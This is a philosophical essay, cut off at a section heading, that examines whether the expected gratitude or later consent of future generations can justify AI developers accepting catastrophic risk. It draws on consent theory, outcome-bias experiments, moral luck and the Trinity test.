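# Can the expected gratitude of future people justify taking risks with AI?

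## What the appeal to later approval claims

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may endanger many people who have no part in the decision, including small children and people who do not exist yet. One defence of going ahead is that if the technology turns out well, today's children and their descendants will lead better lives than they otherwise would have, and will look back on the decision with approval. Parents make the same argument to children who don't want to practise the piano. Since the 1970s philosophers have debated whether later approval justifies anything, mostly in discussions of *paternalism*, which means interfering with people for their own good, against or without their will.

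The AI in question is usually *transformative AI*. *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, which Karnofsky wrote in 2016 for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, defines this as future AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. His colleague Muehlhauser found, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, that most newcomers misunderstood the definition, partly because the phrase "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being, and on these the original industrial revolution was a far larger change than the Black Death or the two world wars.

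The possible harms are on the same scale. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, has a reference entry, *Existential catastrophe*, that defines the term as an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Besides human extinction, Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, counts an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys rival definitions, which differ over whether to measure the loss in potential or in expected value, among other things. For an argument about later approval, it matters more whether the catastrophe leaves survivors who could complain, as a collapse or a dystopia would and extinction would not.

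### Kinds of consent

Consent can make an act permissible that would otherwise be wrong. A hairdresser who cuts your hair with your agreement does you no wrong, and a stranger who does it without asking does. Not every "yes" has this effect, though. A. John Simmons, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consent* (1998), groups the conditions under five heads: the person must know the crucial facts, intend to consent, be competent to do so, choose voluntarily, and agree to something that consent is able to permit. (Most legal systems will not enforce an agreement to become a slave.)

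Philosophers also sort consent by when a person gives it. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, distinguishes *prior consent*, given before the act, *concurrent consent*, given during it, and *subsequent consent*, given afterwards. Sun (2025), in *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, discusses the real case of a woman named Jessica who went canyon swinging. Earlier that day, she told her boyfriend to push her off the cliff if she could not bring herself to jump. At the edge she changed her mind and begged him not to, but he pushed her anyway. Afterwards she was glad that he had. Jessica gave prior consent but refused at the time, and whether her later gladness amounts to consent is disputed. Chwang thinks that consenting to something after the fact means not minding it, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation. A person can be very glad of how things turned out and still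 press that claim. Sun thinks that the boyfriend wronged Jessica whatever she felt about it later.

*Hypothetical consent* is consent that nobody ever gives. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, begins with an unconscious patient who needs a blood transfusion to survive. She cannot agree to it, but she surely would if she were awake, and perhaps that is enough to justify giving it. Simmons counts this kind of case as justification by consent, because it concerns what a real person would have agreed to had she been able. He is more sceptical of appeals to what fully rational people would agree to, or to what people would have said if pressed for an answer. He regards those appeals as ways of showing that an arrangement is good or acceptable, which it could be without anybody's consent.

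Enoch sets out two standing objections to hypothetical consent. The first is that consenting means exercising a power, and you have not exercised a power just because you would have in other circumstances, much as a runner does not get a medal for a race she would have won on another day. The second is that the patient would presumably agree because she wants to go on living, and that wish already seems to be reason enough for the transfusion, so the imagined consent adds nothing. Enoch believes that hypothetical consent survives these objections in some cases. On his account, it can answer the worry that a decision is alien to the person's own deep commitments, but it cannot give her the final say, because she never had it.

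A developer who counts on the gratitude of later generations is relying on *anticipated approval*, a prediction that the people affected will approve of the act once it is over. This is slightly different from both hypothetical and subsequent consent, though "I know you'll thank me" reasoning tends to blur the difference. Unlike hypothetical consent, anticipated approval concerns attitudes that real people will actually have or fail to have, so the prediction can turn out false. It is available when the developer has to decide, which subsequent consent is not, but it is only a forecast made by someone other than the people whose approval is being predicted.

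### The argument in steps

Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, calls the everyday version of this reasoning "Predictive Glad" and sets it out in order to reject it. In one of her examples, a parent is deciding whether to make Madison take classes for the SAT, the American college entrance test. The parent reasons that Madison will complain now but will be glad when she gets into a prestigious college, so it is okay to make her take them. By "glad", Howard means preferring that things turned out as they did, which is more than having a warm feeling.

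Applied to AI, and with the missing premise filled in, the argument looks like this:

1. Going ahead with transformative AI puts young children and people not yet born at risk, and nobody can ask them for their consent beforehand.
2. If the AI goes well, these people will be glad that the developer went ahead.
3. Where nobody can ask for consent, a well-founded prediction of later approval can stand in for it.
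4. So the developer may take the risk.

Parents leave out step 3 when they say "you'll thank me". Without it, step 2 is only a claim about the psychology of future people, and implies nothing about what anyone may do today.

The argument also has a gap before step 4. Howard says her version shows only that an act is a permissible way to treat one particular person, not that it is permissible all things considered, because other people may be involved. Madison may be glad of the classes, but she already has the advantages of a private school, and the money might have been spent more justly on something else. The developer wants the wider conclusion. Even if steps 1 to 3 were all true of today's six-year-olds, they would establish only how the developer may treat those children, and the developer would still owe their grandparents a separate justification.

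Step 2 predicts that later people will be glad if the AI goes well. It is unclear what exactly they would be approving, since people can enjoy the winnings of a bet and still think that nobody had the right to place it. There is some evidence on how reliable such predictions are, from people whom doctors treated, or enrolled in research, without their consent. Step 2 also covers only the outcomes in which the AI goes well, so whether it supports the conclusion depends on how one counts the outcomes in which no one is left to approve or object.

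The claim in step 3 is that predicted approval can stand in for consent. Philosophers of paternalism ask whether consent given after an act can make the act permissible at the time. Even if it can, it matters whether people would have approved just as warmly had the developer waited, and whether they approve only because the act shaped their values or affected which people exist. The conclusion in step 4 leaves open whether writers who defend accepting a risk from AI rely on this argument, and whether another test, such as requiring a justification that holds in every outcome, would be better than predicting gratitude.

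### Piano lessons and extinction

Suppose a mother makes her eight-year-old daughter practise the piano for half an hour every day. The girl protests, but the mother expects her to be thankful at thirty. This meets the three conditions for paternalism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*: the mother interferes with her daughter's liberty or autonomy, without her consent, and only because she believes it will be good for the girl. Most people think the mother acts within her rights. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* treats such parenting as a wager on the child's later agreement. It bases the parent's right to interfere on the child's undeveloped capacities. Children find it very hard, for instance, to put off a pleasure for long.

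The developer and the mother both expect thanks from people who have not agreed, but they differ in nearly every other way.

The daughter already exists, and her mother knows her, can watch how she takes to the instrument, and can stop the lessons if they make her miserable. Many of the people whose thanks the developer expects do not exist yet. The lessons are also for the girl's sake, whereas a developer that goes ahead stands to gain money and influence, so it seems to fail the encyclopedia's third condition. That need not defeat the developer's case, since the entry itself suggests that "only" may be too strong. People often act from mixed motives, and a mother may take some pride in a musical daughter. But a developer that profits from taking a risk is not the most reliable judge of how grateful the people exposed to it will be.

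If the lessons go badly, they mostly harm one child, but if the AI goes badly, it harms everyone, including adults who never asked for the benefits. The word "paternalism" also fits the AI case less well. Dworkin distinguishes paternalism from protecting people from one another by asking whether those harmed could avoid the harm if they chose. Smokers can choose not to smoke, but people who live beside a polluting factory have to breathe its fumes. In this respect, a developer that creates a risk of extinction is much more like the factory than like the mother, and we do not normally excuse factory owners because their neighbours' children will one day appreciate the products.

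The last difference, which is specific to the AI case, is that the people whose approval is predicted may never exist. The daughter will almost certainly live to be thirty, and the mother may then hear from her that the prediction was wrong. If the developer's gamble ends in extinction, there will be no later generations, so the developer can hear from them only if the gamble succeeds.

### Who could answer, and when

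"The people affected" lumps together three groups whose positions are quite different: adults alive now, children alive now, and people not yet born.

Adults alive now can say whether they accept a risk. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether he should jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would refuse, but the driver at least asked them. Häggström contrasts him with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was deciding in August 2025 whether to release GPT-5. In Häggström's view, the decision put the lives of eight billion people at stake, and Altman had asked very few of them, or perhaps none.

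Asking everybody is hard. If each person has a veto, no large project that affects many people can ever go ahead. If not, some people bear the risk without having agreed to it, and the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom Häggström cites, objects to calling that informed consent. Häggström proposes collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. Elections may never meet those conditions, but step 1 of the argument is still false of adults, and if they say no, a prediction of their later approval has to outweigh an actual refusal. The central puzzle about consent after the fact, according to Davis (2004) in *Precedent autonomy and subsequent consent*, is how a person's future agreement can justify interfering with her if she refuses now.

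The piano case fits young children alive now better than it fits anyone else. A four-year-old cannot give binding consent to a risk of this kind because, on the usual view as Sun explains it, young children lack the competence and understanding that an autonomous choice requires. There is no sharp line here, and a sixteen-year-old may have a good opinion. But a four-year-old is a definite person who exists whether the developer goes ahead or waits, and in fifteen years or so, if she is still alive, she will be able to say whether she approves.

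People not yet born cannot be asked, so they have neither agreed nor refused. Simmons argues that our ancestors had no authority to consent for us. If that is right, it is hard to see how we could have the authority to consent for our descendants, and even the well-informed election that Häggström hopes for would not supply their consent. The developer's decision may also affect which people are born, a complication that does not arise for the four-year-old.

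### A running example

Suppose a developer can either go ahead with a new AI system now or wait. If the developer goes ahead, there is a probability *p* = 10% that this causes human extinction. In the other 90% of cases the outcome is good, and there is a probability *a* = 95% that a person living afterward would approve of the decision to go ahead.

These figures are invented for illustration, and the division into two outcomes is a simplification that leaves out Ord's collapse and dystopia. Häggström puts the actual risk in double-digit percentages, though he grants that others can contest this, and he quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson as willing to accept any risk below 2%. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, not counting people who would have been born later.

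The two percentages have different bases. The 10% is a share of everything that might happen if the developer goes ahead, while the 95% applies only within the good outcome and would be the same if *p* were one in a million or nine in ten. The 95% also does not measure how many people would have approved if the developer had waited.

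## What exactly would later people approve?

Anyone who predicts 95% approval, as in the running example, has to say which attitude they are predicting and what it is about. A later person might be thankful for a cure that the AI made possible, relieved to be alive, willing to let the matter drop, or convinced that the developer chose well. People commonly call all of these approval and easily slide from one to another. In the passage on parental wagers that Chwang quotes, Dworkin moves within a few lines from the child's "subsequent recognition of the wisdom of his restrictions" to what the child "will come to welcome", though a child can welcome something without thinking it was wise.

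### Being glad of a wrong

In an example from Chwang, a prankster throws your bag into a river, and neither of you knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into it. When you find out, you will probably be glad the bag went into the water, but you can still ask the prankster to pay for your soaked belongings.

Chwang also discusses a case with higher stakes, from Donald VanDeVeer's 1986 book *Paternalistic Intervention*. Thugs knock out a traveller, and she misses her flight. The plane explodes, killing everyone on board. She would have died if the thugs had left her alone, so all things considered she prefers that they attacked her. She can still think they acted wrongly and demand compensation. VanDeVeer meant the case to count against the whole idea of consent after the fact. Chwang, who defends that idea, agrees that the thugs acted wrongly but thinks the case is a problem only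 for people who confuse consent with gratitude.

In both stories, the benefit is a coincidence. The prankster didn't know about the scorpion, and the thugs presumably didn't know about the bomb, so neither acted to bring about the benefit. The developer is in a better position because it is aiming at the benefits that later people would be glad of. If the thugs had known about the bomb and had no time to explain, most of us would judge them quite differently. But we would be judging them by what they knew when they hit her, and it is hard to see what her later gladness would add.

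### Consent, acceptance and forgiveness

Chwang thinks that consenting to an act means not minding it and giving up any claim to compensation. On this view, you can consent to an act without wanting it. For example, you can agree to go to a friend's favourite restaurant while wishing you were going to your own. Chwang thinks that in the clearest cases of consent after the fact, the person does not welcome the act at all. A graduate student once cited a draft of his article in a dissertation and only then asked for permission. Chwang had no desire for the student to cite it, but he didn't mind, and he said so.

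Gladness and consent can therefore each occur without the other. If 95% of later people were happy with the outcome, we still wouldn't know how many of them had given up a claim against the developer. Someone might enjoy a long, healthy life thanks to AI and still hold that the developer owed her something, perhaps a share of its profits, for exposing her to a 10% chance of death when she was four. Chwang adds in a note that having no attitude is different from not minding. A person who has never thought about the decision has not consented to it, and after a century or two almost nobody may have thought about it.

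People can also simply accept how things are. Howard points out that you can accept a situation you think is unjust because you can't imagine anything better or because rejecting it would require too great a sacrifice. People born into a world transformed by AI may accept it much as most of us accept the borders of the country we were born in, without having formed any view of the wars that led to them.

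Chwang isn't sure whether consent after the fact might just be forgiveness. He asks whether you could forgive your brother for betraying you and still take him to court over it. His intuition is that you couldn't, but he admits that it is weak and that some people disagree. Forgiveness also poses a more basic problem for a developer, because people normally forgive only what they regard as wrong. If later generations forgive the developer for gambling with their lives, they agree with its critics that the gamble was wrong.

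### Kasachkoff's case against gratitude

"You'll thank me" is, on its face, a prediction of gratitude. Manela (2019), in *Does Gratitude to R for φ-ing Imply Gratitude that R φ-ed?*, distinguishes being grateful *to* someone *for* doing something from being grateful *that* they did it (φ stands for any action). He notes that many people find it plausible that the first implies the second. The reverse inference seems much less plausible. The traveller may be grateful that the thugs knocked her out, but she would hardly be grateful to them. Much of the gratitude people might feel in a prosperous future could likewise be gratitude that things went well, without being gratitude to anyone in particular.

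Tziporah Kasachkoff's article *Paternalism: Does Gratitude Make It Okay?* (1994) argues that gratitude cannot replace consent. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, takes up her argument that consent is meant to make an act permissible, so it has to come before the act. If someone steals your property and you later approve, your approval does not turn the theft into borrowing. Gunderson adds that a right is supposed to keep other people out, and it would do this badly if everyone had to wait and see whether the owner later approved of the intrusion.

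In a passage that Chwang quotes, Kasachkoff also imagines someone who becomes grateful for a paternalistic act but regrets it after her values change again. Kasachkoff asks how many such reversals we should allow to alter our judgement of the act. With AI, the difficulty would extend over generations. Suppose 95% of the people alive in 2060 are grateful to the developer but only 40% of those alive in 2160 are. The developer's decision did not get worse in the meantime, so if gratitude justified it in 2060, it is hard to say what became of that justification.

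Chwang fairly objects that Kasachkoff describes Dworkin as proposing that later gratitude can justify paternalism, although Dworkin never used the word "gratitude". Kasachkoff's argument from reversals doesn't depend on that reading, because people can also change their minds about consent. But defenders of the argument from later approval don't have to rest it on gratitude. They can say they are predicting consent in Chwang's sense, but then they have to show that consent still counts when it comes late. Or they can say that later people will judge the decision to have been a good one.

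### The gambled college fund

Howard calls that judgement "endorsement" and explains it with the example of a parent who risks a child's modest college fund on slot machines and quadruples it. The child may be very happy with the money without thinking the parent was justified in risking the fund.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the fund held $20,000, and the father had a one in five chance of turning it into $80,000 and would otherwise have lost it all. The bet would leave an average of 0.2 × $80,000 = $16,000, so it was a bad bet even financially. When the daughter turns eighteen, we can ask her whether she would rather have $80,000 or $20,000, and whether her father should have gone to the casino. We can't infer her answer to the second question from her answer to the first. The father can predict with near certainty that she will be glad if he wins, but he could have predicted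 the same if his chance of winning had been one in a thousand.

The father in this story was trying to bring about the very benefit that his daughter enjoys, so nobody can dismiss the case as a coincidence like the scorpion. But the AI developer has much better odds than the father had (90% against 20%), the possible gains are larger, and the possible loss is incomparably worse than losing a college fund. A defender of the developer could reasonably say that the developer's bet, unlike the father's, was sensible. The defender would still have to justify the bet without relying on the prediction that the winners will be pleased.

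Howard also requires that the later attitude be reasonable and that the person have adequate knowledge of her situation. In the college fund case, that knowledge presumably includes the odds. If the father says only that he "invested" the money, his daughter may approve because she misunderstands what he did.

Endorsement does not require a good result either. Suppose he had put the fund into a cautious mix of shares and bonds, and the market had collapsed the year before she needed the money. She would be sorry, and she might still think that he had decided well. (Howard goes on to argue that even a well-founded prediction of endorsement is not enough, because it ignores what the child would have thought of the alternatives.)

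### Gauguin and moral luck

Some philosophers doubt that a decision can be judged so separately from its result. Bernard Williams's essay *Moral Luck* (1976) imagines a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who leaves a family that needs him and goes to Tahiti to paint. He cannot know beforehand whether he will become a great painter. Williams held that only success could justify the choice, so when he leaves, the painter cannot show that it is justified. Williams also thought the kind of failure matters. If an injury on the way ends the painter's career, his choice is never justified, but it isn't shown to be wrong either. If he reaches Tahiti and turns out to have no great gift, the choice was unjustified.

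By the same reasoning, a developer whose AI cures most diseases might have been right to go ahead, but would have been wrong, with the same evidence, if the AI had killed everyone. Later people who said "it worked, so they were right" would then be making no mistake.

Williams himself allowed that even a successful Gauguin may be unable to justify himself to the people he left behind, who may still have a fair complaint. Thomas Nagel based his main objection to Williams on this concession. If success settles how Gauguin feels about his own life but does not let him justify himself to others, then perhaps those feelings are not moral ones, and the case does not show that moral justification depends on luck. Nagel did accept that luck affects moral judgment in other cases, as when we blame a careless driver more because a child happened to run into the road. But his reply about Gauguin seems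 right, and it bears directly on the developer, which needs a justification that it can offer to the people it put at risk. The developer also needs that justification before it acts, and on Williams's view none is available then.

### Outcome bias

People find it hard to judge a decision without being influenced by its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988) ran five experiments on this in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*. They recognised that it often makes sense to judge a decision partly by its outcome, because the outcome is a clue to what the decision maker knew. When a space shuttle explodes, it is reasonable to suspect that someone decided badly. So they told participants everything relevant that the decision maker knew, including the odds. With that information, the outcome should have made no difference to participants' judgements.

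In one study, twenty students rated a physician's decision to go ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man whose heart condition caused him pain and had forced him to stop working. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have it die from it. The scale ran from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision inexcusable). On average, the students rated the decision 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when it killed him. Each student rated both versions, and many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, so the true gap may well be larger.

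Baron and Hershey found a difference in the same direction in all five experiments:

| Experiment | Participants | What they judged | Difference that the outcome made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 15 medical decisions, from −3 to 3 | 0.70 points higher after a good outcome |
| 2 | 41 | 12 medical decisions, from −30 to 30 | 3.50 to 4.97 points higher, depending on the kind of decision |
| 3 | 40 | 16 choices between sums of money and gambles, from −30 to 30 | 9.91 points higher when a gamble paid off |
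| 4 | 29 | 12 medical decisions, from −30 to 30, and the physician's competence, from 0 to 100 | 2.90 points higher for the decision and 3.41 for competence |
| 5 | 111 | Whether to let another student choose gambles for them | After wins, 18 became more willing and 1 less; after losses, 5 became more willing and 20 less |

The gambles in the third experiment gave participants the least reason to judge a decision by its outcome. Participants could assume that a fair roulette wheel determined the results and that the person choosing knew no more than they did. In one case, a man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On average, participants rated his choice as good (7.5) when he won and bad (−6.5) when he got nothing.

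The participants in the fifth experiment were students in Baron's course on thinking and decision-making. They imagined that another student was choosing for both of them between an ordinary deck of cards and a "mystery deck" with an unknown proportion of red cards. A red card won each of them $20. After two wins, the participants were more willing to let the other student keep choosing, even in a version where the student who lost had reasoned better by giving up on the mystery deck after drawing a black card from it.

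Knowing about the bias doesn't seem to prevent it. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight participants in their first experiment whether the outcome ought to count. One was unsure, and the other seven said it shouldn't, although they had let it count in the experiment.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass story online with 692 people, a much larger sample than the original twenty. They registered their predictions in advance and showed each person only one version, so nobody could compare a success with a failure. When the physician made the decision, the average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient himself decided, the ratings were 1.76 and 0.90. These gaps are 1.10 and 0.77 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*,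 an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as a successful replication and includes no other attempt.

In the replication, most of the people Aiyer and colleagues asked thought that one *should* consider the outcome when evaluating the decision, which makes the word "bias" a little awkward. Only 44 out of 705 leaned the other way, and they also gave higher ratings after a success than after a failure (1.71 against 0.96). Perhaps the majority misunderstood the question, or perhaps many people hold something like Williams's view without having read him. In either case, a forecast that 95% of future people will call the developer's decision correct could easily come true, partly because people tend to call decisions correct when they turn out well.

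Neither study had a group that rated the decision without learning the outcome, as Aiyer and colleagues acknowledge, so the gap in ratings might come from generosity after successes or from harshness after deaths. This matters for AI because only people who live after a good outcome can give a verdict. If the gap is mostly harshness, their verdict might be fairly sound. But most of the participants were judging strangers whose luck made no difference to them, while the survivors would owe their lives to the developer's luck. Neither study tested the effect of such a debt, so I don't know how much it inflates the verdict.

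Survivors would also be prone to hindsight bias. Baron and Hershey describe a 1975 study in which Baruch Fischhoff told people how a story ended and asked them what probability others who did not know the ending would have given it. Their guesses were too high. Baron and Hershey avoided this effect in their own experiments by stating the odds. A generation that grew up safely with advanced AI might have no stated odds to refer to, and would probably come to think that extinction was never very likely.

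### The Trinity test

People alive today are already the later generation for one decision of this kind. As Häggström recounts, some physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, thought a nuclear explosion might start a chain reaction that ignited the atmosphere and ended life on Earth. The consensus was that it probably wouldn't, but with so much at stake, three physicists studied the risk more closely. They also concluded that ignition was very unlikely, but they ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. The project detonated the bomb in the Trinity test in July 1945. Physicists now know that it couldn't have ignited the atmosphere.

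The report that Häggström cites is dated 1946, a year after the test, so it is only indirect evidence of what those in charge believed on the day. But if the report still called for further work, the project can hardly have settled the question in 1945.

Everyone is glad that the atmosphere is still there. Some people are also glad that the United States got the bomb, and others wish that nobody had. But people can have these feelings about the outcome without endorsing or condemning the decision to go ahead while some doubt remained. To judge whether the people in charge were entitled to make that decision, one would want to know how large the doubt was, how much harm a delay of a few months for more calculation would have done in the middle of a war, and whether they could have consulted anyone outside the project. An informed person might endorse or condemn the decision on those grounds.

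The father at the slot machines really could have lost the money, whereas the Trinity test never endangered the atmosphere. The only uncertainty was in what the physicists knew. They still took a risk, though survivors could mistakenly conclude otherwise, because they had to decide with the knowledge they had, and on that knowledge there was a chance, however small, of killing everyone. Similarly, researchers in 2080 might prove that the AI system in the running example had been harmless all along. The survivors would be right to feel relieved, but the developer would still have gone ahead when its best estimate of the risk was 10%.

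Häggström sees the same pattern in OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI released the model while stating in its technical report that GPT-4 was probably not yet able to replicate itself and gather resources on its own, and that further research was needed. GPT-4 did not cause a catastrophe, but that doesn't show that OpenAI knew enough to release it.

### Asking survivors who know the odds

What survivors can learn from having survived depends on whether they already know how large the risk was. If you draw a red card from a mystery deck, you have some reason to think the deck contains a lot of red cards, but drawing one from an ordinary deck teaches you nothing about the deck, because you already knew what was in it. Similarly, survivors who have no idea how dangerous the developer's decision was may take the good outcome as some evidence that the danger was small. If they know that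 *p* was 10%, they learn only that they were among the lucky nine in ten, which gives them no reason to think better of the decision.

The figure *a* in the running example should therefore be the share of informed survivors who endorse the decision. Suppose that 95 of a hundred people living after a good outcome say they are glad the developer went ahead. They then learn that the developer estimated a 10% chance of killing everyone and didn't ask their parents. Most would presumably still be glad, because that only requires preferring what happened. But perhaps only 30 would say the developer was justified. Then *a* would be 30%, because the 95% only measures how many are glad about the outcome. The 95% and 30% are made up, and nobody can collect the real numbers.

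It might help to ask what survivors would advise another civilisation that was about to build the same technology, with the same 10% risk and the same hopes. A survivor who endorses the developer's decision ought to tell them to go ahead. If she would urge them to wait, she does not endorse it, however much she enjoys the life it gave her. So a judge who hears that future people will approve should ask whether survivors who knew *p* would endorse the decision or only welcome the luck.

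## Can later consent make an earlier act permissible?

Any endorsement from later people would come years after the developer acted. Since 1972, when Dworkin published his remarks about parents who wager on their children's later agreement, philosophers have argued about whether agreement that late can justify an act. In the full passage, which Chwang quotes, Dworkin introduces the child's eventual agreement as "an important moral limitation" on parental power. The argument about AI depends on a stronger claim, that later agreement is enough to make an act permissible. If a mother may impose only those restrictions that her daughter will come to see as right, it doesn't follow that she may impose all of them. The daughter might grow up to think that four hours of practice a day had been right, and we could still say that her mother went too far.

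Dworkin never developed the suggestion, and others have read it as a complete justification. Husak, in *Paternalism and Consent*, takes him to mean that a restriction is justified if and only if the child later appreciates it. Rosemary Carter was the first to defend the idea in detail, in her 1977 article "Justifying Paternalism".

### Carter's conditions

Carter treated protection from interference as a right that people can give up. Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, reproduces her conditions in the course of criticising them. (He is the philosopher who later wrote about the thugs and the exploding plane.) A person consents to a paternalistic act, on Carter's account, if either

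1. before the interference, she explicitly consents to it; or
2. after the interference, she
   - explicitly consents to it, or
   - is disposed to consent to it, either on request or on receiving a relevant piece of information.

The last clause makes the theory much easier to satisfy. Suppose a stranger pulls you out of the path of a bicycle, and you forget about it by the evening. You never consent to what he did, but you would have said "of course" if he had asked, and for Carter that is enough. Likewise, it would be enough for people in 2080 to be disposed to say yes to the developer's decision, even if nobody held a referendum on it.

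This brings Carter's view close to hypothetical consent, except that a real person must have the disposition at some time after the act. Carter also doesn't specify which information counts. Consent would be far too easy to get if the person knew about the cures but not the 10% risk. As with endorsement, the most charitable plausible reading is that the person must be disposed to consent once they know all the important facts.

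Van De Veer notes, with approval, that Carter leaves room for other moral considerations even when these conditions are met. His example is an act that causes disaster for others.

### Whether consent can reach back

Van De Veer's best-known objection is about timing. If you have a right, you keep it until you give it up, so if someone interferes with you on Monday and you consent on Friday, you still had the right on Monday. In a passage that Chwang quotes, Van De Veer calls it "surpassingly mysterious" how the later consent could remove the earlier right, and wonders whether the theory needs causes that work backwards in time. Joel Feinberg reached a similar conclusion in his 1986 book *Harm to Self*. He imagined a woman who eventually falls in love with the man who raped her and says she now consents to what he did, and he replied that her forgiveness cannot change history.

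Chwang answers nearly every objection by looking for the same problem in prior consent. Peter Gardner, for example, worried that adults remember their schooldays too fondly and so approve too readily of what their teachers did to them. Chwang replies that people who consent in advance can be just as wishful about the future. We conclude from this only that uninformed consent is worthless, not that all prior consent is, and he thinks we should conclude the same about later consent. This seems right as a reply to Gardner.

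He answers the objection about timing by comparing the case to a bank loan. You can get a loan today because you will later repay it with interest, and nobody finds that mysterious. Similarly, an official may have the power to restrain you now because you will consent to it later.

The reply does show that the idea of later consent is coherent. Some facts about an event depend on what happens afterwards. A battle is the first of a war only if others follow, and this requires no backward causation. But the loan is a poor model of permission, because Chwang needs a case in which a later event settles whether someone was *entitled* to act. The bank may lend you the money because it owns the money and you have both signed an agreement. Your repayment affects whether the loan was wise, but the bank was entitled to make it even if you never repay.

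Chwang has a second version of the reply for people who judge acts by what the agent could reasonably expect. Suppose meddlers trick a surgeon into believing that a patient has agreed to an operation he has refused. By that standard, the surgeon does nothing wrong in operating. Chwang concludes that on this view authority comes from the justified expectation of consent, not from consent itself, and that one can have this expectation about next week's consent as well as yesterday's.

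However, the deceived surgeon thinks the patient has already given his answer, while someone who counts on next week's consent knows that he hasn't. If expecting consent were enough, a surgeon who could predict almost all of her patients' answers could stop asking them. We would object to this because she, rather than the patient, would be deciding whether the operation happens.

### The unsafe bridge

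Chwang's most persuasive example comes from John Stuart Mill. An officer sees a man about to cross an unsafe bridge, has no time to warn him, and seizes him. Chwang thinks the man's later consent explains well why the officer may do this.

Mill gave a simpler explanation, which is that the man doesn't want to fall into the river. The officer was right to grab him even if the man never forgives him for tearing his coat. Husak makes this point about a father who withholds ice cream until his four-year-old, Billy, has eaten his vegetables. Billy may grow up too stubborn or too stupid to see the sense in it, or he may die before he grows up, but we wouldn't decide in any of these cases that the father had been wrong.

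Husak thinks the father is justified because the restriction is reasonable. It interferes with Billy only slightly, health is obviously worth having, the method is likely to work, Billy is in a poor position to decide for himself, and a father has a special responsibility for his son. Each of these five criteria makes paternalism easier to justify, though Husak does not insist that every justified act meet them all. The developer can point to a valuable goal and, in the running example, a 90% chance of reaching it. It does much worse on the other three criteria, because a one in ten chance of death is not a slight interference, most adults can judge whether they want to take that risk, and a company has no special responsibility for other people's children.

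The bridge case also depends on the officer having no time to ask. If he had seen the man coming from half a mile away and chosen to wait behind a bush and tackle him, he could have asked first. Even if later consent can make an act permissible, someone who relies on it when they could have asked first seems open to blame. A doctor who does this can only guess whether her patient will consent afterwards, so she exposes him to an unreasonable risk of being treated with disrespect. If she guesses right, she resembles a drunk driver who got home without hitting anyone. This argument doesn't refute Carter's theory, but it implies that only people who had no chance to ask may rely on it.

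### People who change their minds

The puzzle that Kasachkoff raised about people who keep revising their view of a past act also arises before an act. A patient may say yes to an operation on Monday, no on Tuesday, and yes again on the way into the operating theatre. It is natural to say that the surgeon should go by his last answer before she begins. Chwang has three objections to this:

- There may be no last answer. An extremely fast speaker could say yes one second before the operation, no half a second before, yes a quarter of a second before, and so on.
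- An earlier answer may deserve more weight. The patient may have said no yesterday when he was sober and yes just now when he was drunk.
- A defender of later consent can propose a matching rule, which is to go by the first answer *after* the act.

The fast speaker example is a curiosity, and the drunk patient example raises a good point. But the matching rule would not help anyone who justifies an act by saying "you'll thank me". The mother in the piano example is counting on what her daughter will say at thirty, not at the end of a half-hour practice, and it is hard to say why thirty should count for more than nineteen or sixty.

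A surgeon has less trouble deciding which of a patient's changing attitudes counts. She must decide at some point whether to operate, and she can go by the latest answer the patient gave with a clear head. If he regrets it next year, he still agreed. Someone who relies on later consent has no such cut-off, because the person affected can keep changing her mind for as long as she lives. Chwang admits that the problem becomes more burdensome once later consent counts, but he thinks it should, since a considerate person ought to think about how others will feel afterwards. That is a good reason to consider their later feelings, but it doesn't settle which of those feelings gives permission.

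Feinberg proposed that we follow whichever decision the person made most voluntarily, with the earlier decision perhaps taking precedence in a tie. Chwang tests this with a creature that spends its life in a mental fog, happily wearing a red hat. During its only five minutes of lucidity, it decides that the hat is demeaning and orders you never to let it wear the hat again. Chwang has no firm view about whether you should obey. Husak gives more ordinary evidence that a clear-headed decision can be a bad guide. Young adults often say they would rather die than live with a severe disability, but people who come to have the disability frequently cling to life.

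John Davis offered a different answer in 2004, which gives the person herself the final say. Suppose a girl refuses a vaccination at four but at twenty prefers to have had it. At twenty she may also have a third preference, about which of these two conflicting preferences the doctor should have satisfied. Davis argues that respecting her autonomy means following this third preference, even though she doesn't have it yet at the time of the vaccination. He thinks we can respect a wish long before or after someone has it, much as we can celebrate an event long after it happened. People whose competence is growing tend to form this third preference later, while people whose competence is declining, such as someone who expects to develop dementia, tend to form it earlier.

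This seems the best account of the parental cases because it explains why the adult's opinion outranks the child's without assuming that later opinions are always better. But it only settles conflicts between one person's earlier and later opinions. Suppose a man alive today refuses the risk from AI, and a woman born in 2050 is glad the developer took it. They are different people, so her preference about how to settle their disagreement has no special authority over him.

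### Refusals at the time

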